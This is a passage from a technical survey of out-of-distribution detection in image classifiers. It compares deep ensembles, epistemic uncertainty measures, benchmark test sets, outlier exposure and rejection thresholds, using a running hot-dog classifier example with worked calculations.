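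The epistemic part was also higher for familiar photos that the ensemble got wrong. With the smallest mask, it separated the ensemble's errors on ImageNet photos from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.846, close to the 0.856 for detecting ImageNet-R. A high epistemic score could therefore mean that a photo is unfamiliar or that it is familiar but difficult. This ambiguity may not matter if an app uses the score only to decide when not to trust a label, but it does matter to a developer who uses the score to find gaps in the training data.

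Vashurin and colleagues point out that, given an unfamiliar image, each ensemble member may spread its probability over many classes instead of confidently disagreeing with the others. This raises the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. They add that an ImageNet photo with a grey patch is also unlike the training data, so their test is closer to separating near-OOD images from far-OOD ones. Even so, the result is consistent with the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between the aleatoric and epistemic parts using other methods.

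### How training changes the ranking of detectors

Hofman and colleagues tested deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 in two papers, using the same formula, network design and public code for the network. The AUROCs in the two papers still differ by more than most of the gaps between methods.

| Unfamiliar images | Ensemble in the 2025 paper | Ensemble in the 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.901 |
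| Scenery | 0.856 | 0.897 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.948 |

The 2025 ensemble had five networks, each trained for 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.001. The 2026 ensemble had ten, each trained for 200 passes at a rate that started at 0.1. The ensembles differ in both size and training, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. But the single network in the 2026 benchmark reached 0.872 on CIFAR-100, slightly better than the 2025 ensemble, so the training probably accounts for much of the difference.

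Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores on networks that differed in design, training method and training data. Each score is computed from a single network, so the study tests detectors in general rather than ensemble disagreement. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of photos that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. The OOD tests left out familiar photos that the network misclassified, so that a detector wouldn't get credit for flagging ordinary errors.

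They also sorted the OOD test sets into three groups, near, middle and far, instead of the usual two. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure each set's distance from the training data. House numbers were in the middle group for classifiers trained on CIFAR but in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

For convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on the logits, such as the energy score, did best on near-OOD images. As the images became less like the training data, scores that compare a photo's features with those typical of each class, or with the boundaries between classes, did better. For vision transformers, which had extensive pretraining, different scores did best, many of which measure how much of a photo's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary.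 ViM, for example, turns that part into an extra logit for "none of these classes".

This leftover part can contain information that the logits don't, because the final layer may give it almost no weight. In the two-feature classifier from earlier, the training photos vary only along the line where sausage and ketchup increase together. A shoe with ketchup on it is off that line, and adding more ketchup makes the logit larger without bringing the shoe any closer to the line. A real network's features would be much less tidy.

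Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these patterns to neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained classifiers to map all photos of a class to nearly the same features. In the fully collapsed state, the classes' average features are also evenly spaced, and each class's weights in the final layer point in the same direction as its average features. The convolutional networks were close to this state, but the transformers weren't. On a measure of how far the weights deviate from the class averages, the convolutional networks scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers 0.85 to 1.27.

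The researchers used eight such measurements to predict which detectors would suit a network, without showing the network any unfamiliar images. They fitted the prediction rule on one family of convolutional networks and applied it to another, where it recommended about eight of the 22 detectors for each network. The gap between the best recommended detector and the best of all 22 was smaller than the gap for the best fixed detector, by 55% on near-OOD images, 75% in the middle group and 80% on far-OOD images.

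Much of this gain comes from having eight detectors to try. By the paper's figures, a random list of eight would have reduced the gap by about 30%, 61% and 44%. A developer would still have to pick one detector from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks, the recommended lists were no better than random ones, so the method seems to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

Krumpl and colleagues, as summarised by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best for all the recipes. Detection improved along with accuracy on familiar photos up to the level of the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that reach higher accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training photos. A developer who updates the classifier to make it more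 accurate should therefore test the detector again.

### What the test sets contain

A test of OOD detection can also go wrong because of its images. Many collections of supposedly unfamiliar photos include some that show a known class, perhaps in the background. A detector that correctly treats these as familiar loses points for it. If a share c of the unfamiliar set really contains known classes, and these photos get the same range of scores as other familiar photos, the measured AUROC is

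A_measured = (1 − c)·A + c·0.5

where A is the AUROC on the photos that really are unfamiliar. With c = 0.2, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78, and a perfect detector scores only 0.90. The differences between detectors also shrink by a fifth.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") was designed to avoid this. Each of its 5,879 images was inspected to make sure that it contained nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The images are in 64 categories, so researchers can see which kinds of object a detector misses. NINCO also comes with 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older test sets and 17 sets of artificial images that test for specific weaknesses.

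The deep ensemble probably did much worse on SSB-hard than on NINCO mainly because SSB-hard's unfamiliar images are harder to detect. Its 49,000 images come from the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's. Some may also contain familiar objects, but if the truly unfamiliar photos in both sets were equally easy to detect, about 38% of SSB-hard's images would have to show known classes to lower the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.717, which seems too many.

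The scenery photos used to test the food classifier include restaurants, and some of those probably show plates of food. But the Laplace approximation reached 0.996 on the scenery photos, so by the same formula, at most 0.8% of them scored like ordinary photos of food.

Pretraining makes it less clear which images count as unfamiliar. The food classifier was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has many thousands of classes, before it learned the 101 dishes. The pretraining images almost certainly included many of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-100, although the classifier was never trained to tell them apart from food. Its good results may depend partly on features it learned from those objects, which a network trained only on food might lack.

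Test photos can also influence which version of a network researchers keep. Vashurin and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos after every pass through the training data and kept the most accurate version. Their 499 familiar test photos came from the same 50,000. The effect is probably small, because each photo had little influence on the choice, but it could make the familiar photos look slightly more familiar to the network than new ones would. Hofman and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the network with one part of the validation photos and testing it with another.

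Even a clean test set may not contain the photos that matter for the app. NINCO excludes any picture with an object from ImageNet's classes, which include "hotdog" and "running shoe", so it would exclude a hot dog with popcorn on top or a running shoe with ketchup on it. NINCO, SSB-hard and CIFAR-100 test new kinds of object, and ImageNet-R tests familiar objects in a new style. None of them tests a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar sauce. The birdless lakes and bald men from earlier come closer, but nobody seems to have tested an ensemble's disagreement on them.

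## Whether doubt about the label can reveal an unfamiliar input

Even a perfect estimate of a classifier's uncertainty might be a poor detector of unfamiliar photos. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach has this problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits a photo, whereas detection is about whether the photo came from a different source than the training data.

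Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog "truck" if dogs have some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. They argue that training gave the classifier no reason to learn the difference between dogs and trucks. They don't claim that detection is inherently difficult, since dogs are easy to tell from trucks.

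Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write out the ideal score for detection:

S*(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

The ratio score divides how common a kind of photo is in the other source by how common it is in the training data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, no other score catches more unfamiliar photos at the same rate of false alarms. If photos of sauce on clothing make up 1 in 10,000 training photos but 1 in 10 photos from the other source, their ratio is 1,000, whatever their labels. Mutual information depends only on the models' label probabilities. In practice, photos that score high on one measure can still score high on the other, and the dispute is about how often they do.

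### Errors in both directions

ImageNet gives each photo one label, but many of its photos show several things that each have their own class, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the photos with more than one valid label. They then tried to separate these familiar photos from photos of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, taken from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024). Scores based on the classifier's output had an AUROC of only about 0.6, so when one photo of each kind was compared, the familiar one was scored as more unfamiliar roughly four times out of ten.

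This result is evidence against total uncertainty more than against epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty measures how much the networks disagree, so it stays low when they all split their probability evenly between "desk" and "keyboard". In practice, it is harder to separate from doubt about the label, because the epistemic estimates of Vashurin and colleagues were also higher for familiar photos that their ensemble got wrong.

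Mutual information doesn't help with the opposite error, where a classifier is confident about an unfamiliar photo and other networks would give it the same label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, a two-label task similar to the Not Hotdog app's, and then gave it photos of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", with nearly the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

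They also tested 14 models trained on or adapted to ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 for four of them, first with the softmax baseline as the score and then with the largest logit.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, logit | iNaturalist, softmax | iNaturalist, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 73.9% | 72.7% |
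| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% | 62.7% | 62.4% |

Averaged over all 14 models and three test sets, the softmax baseline accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar photos, and the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy each accepted more than 60%. The largest logit accepted only 49% of the textures, but on one group of textures, "striped", every output-based score did about as well as guessing.

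Newer models and detectors still have this problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) built its unfamiliar set from images in ImageNet's validation set and tried 21 detectors on each of several supervised models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every model accepted most of the unfamiliar ones, even with its best detector.

### A classifier trained on the unfamiliar photos

Some of these errors might come from a poor choice of score. To estimate how much a better score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of an ImageNet network to separate familiar from unfamiliar photos. They call it an oracle because it learns from labelled examples of both kinds, which a real detector doesn't have. They then tested it on photos that weren't in its training set.

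The oracle still made errors on the harder sets. For ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest model Li and colleagues tried. They call this error irreducible and conclude that no method based on the same features can avoid it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the oracle is linear. The four rules from the earlier ketchup example are a counterexample. The familiar photos are hot dogs with ketchup and shoes without it, and the unfamiliar ones are hot dogs without ketchup and shoes with it. If both kinds are equally common in each group, every linear score of the two features has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The disagreement between the four rules is 0 bits for every familiar photo and 1 bit for every unfamiliar one, so its AUROC is 1. Real networks have hundreds of features, which makes a linear oracle much stronger than in this example. The oracle's error is therefore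 a useful estimate of what the features lack, but not a strict limit. The estimate also applies to one network's features, while an ensemble has several sets.

Still, as in the earlier mustard example, no score can separate two photos with identical features. Li and colleagues studied a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

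Much of the remaining error came from not knowing which features to use. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that best separated the familiar photos from a particular unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the transformers, the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and wildlife. A developer who doesn't know what users will photograph can't choose the best combinations in advance.

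Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and reports a similar gap. The paper measures how a network's internal representation of an input shifts when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs detected the unfamiliar ones from these shifts with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar inputs closed the gap. When the unfamiliar class was forum posts about Mac hardware, for example, the labelled classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

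Balachandran also found that a mistake in the test had caused one detector's very low score. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned memos that were supposed to be unfamiliar but had been in the network's training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, not as a rebuttal, but it means that a very low score on a single test is weak evidence for their claim.

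### Unlimited training data

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't measure unfamiliarity, because with unlimited familiar data the posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights. Epistemic uncertainty would then fall to zero for every photo, including unfamiliar ones.

They illustrated this with the last-layer Laplace approximation. They took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer that sorts photos into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training photos, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a single ordinary classifier. They plotted the top probability of the averaged prediction, not the mutual information, so the experiment doesn't directly test the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

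Whether the argument holds in general depends on whether the training photos determine every weight. The following calculation is original and doesn't come from Li and colleagues. Under the last-layer Laplace approximation, the variance of a new photo's logit is

v = Σ_j (φ·u_j)² / (n·a_j + 1/τ²)

where φ is the photo's feature vector, the u_j are perpendicular directions in feature space, n is the number of training photos and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. The number a_j is how much information an average training photo gives about the weights in direction u_j. If a_j is above zero, that term shrinks towards zero as n grows. If a_j is zero, the term stays at τ²(φ·u_j)² however large n becomes.

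The claim therefore follows if a_j is above zero in every direction. This condition was probably close to true in their experiment, because photos of airplanes, dogs and trucks vary in many ways. It fails for the two-feature classifier, whose training photos vary only along the direction (1, 3). A shoe with ketchup, at (0, 3), lies partly outside that direction.

The table uses the enlarged weights from before, with a fixed bias and τ = 2. It assumes that about 0.7% of the labels are wrong, which keeps the logit of a real hot dog at 5 no matter how many photos there are.

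| Hot dog photos in training | Logit variance, hot dog with ketchup | Logit variance, shoe with ketchup |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00005 | 3.6 |

As the model gets more familiar data, the shoe's epistemic uncertainty levels off at about 0.1 bits, while the hot dog's goes to zero. The two photos therefore become easier to tell apart in this example, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

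When the training labels are perfect, doubt about a new photo's label can disappear even though the posterior over the weights never narrows completely. The logits of the training photos keep growing, very slowly, as photos accumulate. When hot dogs reach a logit of 20 and other photos −20, the average logit for the ketchup shoe is 16. Its standard deviation is still about 1.9, so practically every setting of the weights gives "hotdog".

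The four yes-or-no rules avoid this because they have no logits that can grow. For each rule, p(D | rule) = 1 no matter how many photos from the same source D contains, so the epistemic uncertainty about the ketchup shoe's label stays at one bit.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves a similar result with a different example. All the training inputs come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In another region, a hidden bit determines the label. No amount of data from the first region is informative about the bit, so the mutual information for an input in the second region stays at 1 bit. One labelled example from the second region reduces it to zero. Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty can't be both the mutual information and the part that disappears with more training data.

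*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reported that enough training data can remove epistemic uncertainty, except on out-of-distribution data. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) similarly argues that mutual information disappears where data is plentiful but can remain large elsewhere, and calls this a principled basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

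Doubt about the label can reveal an unfamiliar input, but whether any doubt remains after training depends on which hypotheses the learner starts with. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) describe a learner that considers only two hypotheses, which give different predictions for every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains for any input. If a hot dog classifier considered only "hotdog if there is a sausage" and "hotdog if there is no sausage", one clear photo of a hot dog would rule out the second and remove all doubt about other photos, including those of shoes with ketchup.

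A few training photos that show ketchup without a sausage can also remove the epistemic uncertainty. In the four-rule example, one such photo is enough to determine the shoe's label. If they make up a share η of the photos of other things, the expected epistemic uncertainty after n of those photos is (1 − η)ⁿ bits. With the app's 147,000 photos of other things, that is 0.23 bits if one photo in 100,000 shows ketchup without a sausage, and practically zero if one in 10,000 does. Ketchup on fries or burgers was surely more common than one in 10,000.

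An exact learner choosing among those four rules would therefore label the ketchup shoe correctly and have no reason to flag the photo as unfamiliar. If the app did call such shoes hot dogs, a likely cause is that training settled on the ketchup rule despite the counterexamples. The learner would stay uncertain only about something rarer than ketchup, such as a sauce that appeared on hot dogs and nowhere else.

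### From exact posteriors to real estimates

A deep ensemble may lose some of the uncertainty that an exact posterior would keep. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training pushes weights that the data don't determine close to zero, and they describe a deep ensemble as an average of networks trained this way. This makes ensembles more robust than exact Bayesian averaging when the inputs change, but it also removes a source of disagreement about unfamiliar photos.

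The same paper proposes a prior that makes exact Bayesian networks more robust by giving the weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. In the two-feature classifier, this prior would nearly eliminate the uncertainty about how to split the weight between sausage and ketchup, so the shoe would look almost as familiar as a hot dog.

The disagreement also depends on the scale α of the random starting weights, as in the earlier mustard example. For an ensemble that fits its training data exactly, Young derives a prediction variance of α²‖P_N x‖², where P_N x is the part of the new input outside the directions covered in training. For the ketchup shoe this is 0.9α², which is 3.6 if α is 2 and 0.009 if α is 0.1. Young also proves that, in models trained to make predictions from whole datasets, ensemble disagreement can fall to zero while the true mutual information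 stays positive.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared several estimates of epistemic uncertainty with a reference posterior, using models trained on chemical and physical measurements of white wines and then tested on red ones. To rule out a simple effect of distance, the paper also compared red and white wines that were equally far from the centre of the training data. Within the white wines, methods based on Gaussian processes and the Laplace approximation followed the reference closely, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 after accounting for distance, compared with 0.37 for a deep ensemble. But these methods did not reproduce the rise in the reference uncertainty for red wines, so they lost a signal of unfamiliarity that the exact posterior contained. The test used only eleven measurements per wine, so it is weak evidence about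 photos.

A better approximation of the posterior doesn't always help, though. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, whose posterior they could calculate exactly. With the common ReLU units, the uncertainty didn't follow the location of the training data. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, one familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. Other types of unit did better on simple artificial data but not on images.

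They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs, as in the earlier example with 64 rules. A model whose prior correctly assumes that a pattern repeats should be certain far beyond its training data, so its uncertainty can't reveal that an input is far from that data.

Measured epistemic uncertainty can also be low when there is little data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that it collapsed in large models and sometimes with small training sets, although in theory a larger model or less data should raise it. A fall in the estimate is therefore poor evidence that the posterior has narrowed.

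### The case for using uncertainty anyway

Uncertainty scores can still help detect unfamiliar photos. In the tests on 14 models, the softmax baseline caught 33.5% of unfamiliar photos while flagging 5% of familiar ones, almost seven times as many as guessing would catch. The deep ensemble in the *probly* benchmark had an AUROC of about 0.8 on ImageNet. Neither method requires developers to collect unfamiliar photos, whereas the ideal likelihood ratio requires knowing what those photos will be. Hofman and colleagues conclude that their results help to justify the widespread use of mutual information for detection.

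Uncertainty also flags mistakes on familiar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that classifiers trained with some wrong labels had low confidence in 93.2% of their errors on familiar images. The scores of these images overlapped with those of unfamiliar ones, which lowers a detector's AUROC, but an app meant to avoid wrong answers should reject both groups.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) treats this as a joint task in which a classifier must reject both unfamiliar inputs and difficult familiar ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that methods better than the softmax baseline at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection often did worse than it on the joint task. Choosing a detector by its AUROC alone could therefore lead a developer to build an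 app that shows more wrong answers.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky write that researchers have used the same name for two goals, detecting new classes and detecting failures. Paplhám and colleagues add a third goal, based on regret, which is how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one. For a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret under the log loss, calculated from the model's own posterior. The table applies these goals to four photos, using invented outputs for the app.

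| Photo | Probability of "hotdog" | From a different source? | Expected loss (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theremin | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shoe with ketchup | 0.98 | Yes | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Foil package that holds a hot dog half the time | 0.50 | No | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bratwurst like those in the training photos | 0.90 | No | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Li and colleagues want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By that standard, a detector succeeds if it flags the theremin and the shoe. An app meant to avoid wrong answers should flag the shoe first, then the bratwurst, then the foil package, and should not flag the theremin. A detector with a perfect estimate of regret would flag the shoe and the bratwurst but not the foil package, because no classifier could do better on the package. The app can't calculate these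 losses because it doesn't know the right labels, and its estimate for the shoe would be far too low because it is confident in its label.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the choice of goal matters in practice by comparing 14 methods on CIFAR-10 images. Many people had labelled these images, so the researchers could estimate the true probability of each label and use it to estimate the regret. The ranking by regret was very different from the ranking by OOD detection, and some methods were near the top for one goal and near the bottom for another. Each ranking changed little when the researchers repeated the training, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

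They also prove that if a system has to limit both its errors and its regret, the best score is a weighted sum

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic, with λ between ½ and 1

At λ = ½ this score ranks photos by total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone. No value of λ turns it into the likelihood ratio. A score of this kind suits Not Hotdog better than a perfect detector of unfamiliar photos would, because the user wants a correct label and doesn't care whether theremins are new to the app.

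Both sides still need assumptions about future photos. *SCOD* (2024) shows that no algorithm can reliably learn the joint task from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Its method also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, much like the photos an app's users would submit.

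## Better training data, other detectors and the decision to abstain

A developer can try to correct the app's label for a shoe with ketchup on it, or have the app detect such photos and decline to label them. Correcting the label is better when it works, because the user gets an answer.

### Photos of ketchup on other objects

The most direct fix is to photograph ketchup on shoes, fries and tablecloths and label the photos "not hotdog". In the two-feature classifier, one such photo was enough in theory, or nine if the network could memorise each one. The developer doesn't need a photo of every condiment on every object, because the aim is only to break the link between the condiment and the label. Nine photos for each of 20 condiments come to 180, compared with 20,000 possible pairs of condiment and object. A real network would need more, but the number should still depend mostly on the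 number of condiments.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun support this. An agent (a program that learns to play by trial and error) starts at the left end of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, so the coin and the end of the level went together, as sausage and ketchup do in the two-feature example. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The mistake became less common as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find it anywhere, so the training levels didn't have to cover every position.

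In both cases, the researchers knew which coincidence to break. A developer can photograph ketchup after users complain about it, but a sauce that nobody thought of stays linked to hot dogs. Neuhaus and colleagues showed with ImageNet that people can search for spurious features in advance, but such a search can find only features that are in the training photos.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about a chosen set of other photos, called outliers. Li and colleagues give the loss as

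L = (average of CE(f(x), y) over the training photos) + α · (average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over the outliers)

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for a training photo x with label y, and x′ is an outlier. CE is cross-entropy, the standard training error for classifiers. "Uniform" means an equal probability for every label, and α sets how much the outliers matter. With two labels, the second term for one outlier is

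−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The cross-entropy between a 50/50 target and the network's prediction, using natural logarithms, is 1.97 if the network gives a ketchup shoe a "hotdog" probability of 0.98, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 at a probability of 0.5.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using the TIN-597 image collection as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images that showed the known classes with a changed appearance. These images came from the photo collections STL-10 and CINIC-10, and from a version of CIFAR-10 with added blur, noise and similar damage.

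The size of that loss may be specific to the test. STL-10 consists of ImageNet photos, CINIC-10 includes many, and TIN-597 also comes from ImageNet, so the network may partly have learned to be unsure about anything in ImageNet's style. But a developer who collects outliers from the web runs the same risk, because users' photos of real hot dogs could resemble those outliers.

Outlier exposure has another disadvantage for Not Hotdog, because every outlier has a correct label that the method doesn't use. Suppose that training the two-feature classifier still gives hot dogs with ketchup a logit of 5 and clean shoes a logit of −5. Using shoes with ketchup on them as outliers brings their logit to 0, which requires weights of 5 for sausage and 1.67 for ketchup. Labelling the same shoes "not hotdog" instead gives weights of 10 for sausage and 0 for ketchup.

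| Photo | "Hotdog" probability, ketchup shoes as outliers | "Hotdog" probability, ketchup shoes labelled "not hotdog" |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe with ketchup | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Shoe with ketchup of strength 4 | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Hot dog without ketchup | 0.50 | 0.993 |

The labels give the right answer in all three cases. Outlier exposure makes more sense for a classifier such as one trained on CIFAR-10, which has no correct label for an apple.

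### An extra class for everything else

Such a classifier could instead have an extra class for anything outside its known classes. Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with photos of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". They then tested it on images from the other CIFAR-100 classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

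They measured how similar the classes were using a language model's word representations. This is only a rough guide to how similar pictures look, since "mouse" could be close to "keyboard" because of computer mice, while CIFAR-100's mice are animals. They also used only two outlier classes. The general result is still plausible, because the network only had to learn what separates cups and skyscrapers from keyboards and porcupines.

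Not Hotdog's "not hotdog" class is already an extra class of this kind, with 147,000 examples instead of a few hundred. If few of its photos show ketchup, or the ones that do look nothing like a shoe, the ketchup shoe can be closer to the hot dogs than to this class, just as a hamster is closer to a porcupine than to a cup. The developer needs photos of things that resemble hot dogs, such as bratwursts, empty buns and ketchup on other food, rather than more scenery, which would hardly help.

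Developers can also generate outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a language model trained on synthetic examples of unfamiliar text, which it learned to sort into a third category alongside two ordinary ones. When it could abstain, it made fewer errors on the text it accepted than existing methods did, even though the unfamiliar text was similar in meaning to the familiar text. The same approach might work with generated pictures of sauces on household objects, but developers would still have to decide what to generate.

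### Larger pretrained models

A network trained on many kinds of photo is more likely to have features for both shoes and ketchup. The table gives the FPR95 of three of the networks that Li and colleagues tested with ImageNet's classes as the familiar ones. CLIP learns from images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, largest logit |
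|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The DINOv2 network was the largest they tried and did much better than the ResNet-50, but it still accepted nearly half of the ImageNet-OOD photos with the better of the two scores. Even the oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds, had an error of more than 5% with this network's features.

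Pretraining helps partly because the pretraining data can include the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Across 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of those images, while their accuracy on familiar photos hardly changed. This overlap makes the test less fair, but an app benefits if its network has already been trained on shoes.

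A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, could replace the two-label classifier. Instead of choosing between "hotdog" and "not hotdog", it could describe the photo as a shoe with ketchup on it. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 40,000 pairs of an unusual object and its category, and found a notable drop in performance even for common categories. It didn't test whether the models can flag unusual images, so it doesn't show how well they would work as detectors.

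### Densities and combined scores

Another option is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each possible photo is, and flag the improbable ones. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a better generative model can be a worse detector. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags anything far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A bad model, with its bell curve centred far to the left, flags anything far to the right and gets 0.92, the best possible score in this example.

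The perfect model does worse because it also flags familiar inputs far to the left, where unfamiliar ones almost never occur. The problem also arises in practice. A diffusion model, a type used for generating images, was trained on ImageNet and did reasonably well at detecting wildlife and plants but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on any.

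Combining a classifier's confidence with its features seems more promising for the app. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, want to find confident mistakes, including mistakes on known classes, so their goal suits an app whose photos all have a correct label. Their method removes the 512 main directions in which a network's features vary and keeps what is left over. It then measures the distance from the new photo to the 100th-nearest training photo of the predicted class, counting only photos that the network classified correctly. The final score is

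S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

Here s_m is the percentile of the new photo's confidence score among the scores of correctly classified validation photos. The term s_r is the share of those validation photos that lie further from their neighbours than the new photo does from its own. The weight w comes only from familiar validation photos. A higher S means a more trustworthy label.

For example, suppose a ketchup shoe and a real hot dog both have s_m = 0.4, so the softmax baseline can't separate them. Suppose also that only 2% of correctly classified photos are as unusual as the shoe, while 50% are as unusual as the hot dog. With w = 0.8, the shoe scores −1.52 and the hot dog −0.87.

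Across five networks, the combined score matched or beat the softmax baseline in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unusual images, and the three losses were tiny. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as artistic renditions and objects in odd positions, and smaller where the baseline was already good. Two versions of the same transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Not every combination of a distance and a confidence score works as reliably. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the softmax baseline and found that it helped on textures for some models, but had no clear benefit on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Shin and Kim's explanation is that an ordinary feature distance mostly repeats information already in the softmax.

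### Choosing a threshold

A detector's score is only useful if the app does something with it. The classical rule, as described in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), sets a cost ε for declining to answer and declines whenever the expected loss from answering is higher. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, a two-label app declines when

min(p, 1 − p) > ε

If the app gives a photo of a ketchup-covered shoe a "hotdog" probability of 0.98, the expected loss for that label is 0.02. The app would decline to label the photo only if the penalty for declining were less than a fiftieth of the penalty for a wrong answer. This rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but for this photo they are wrong. Paplhám and colleagues describe an extension that declines when there is a large expected regret, meaning the gap to the best possible predictor, but the app would underestimate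 the regret too.

Developers therefore usually apply the threshold to a separate detector's score, often setting it to accept 95% of familiar validation photos. Suppose that users submit 1,000 photos, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and that the detector wrongly accepts 60% of unfamiliar photos at this threshold (an FPR95 of 60%). It flags 4 of the 10 unfamiliar photos and about 50 (5%) of the 990 familiar ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

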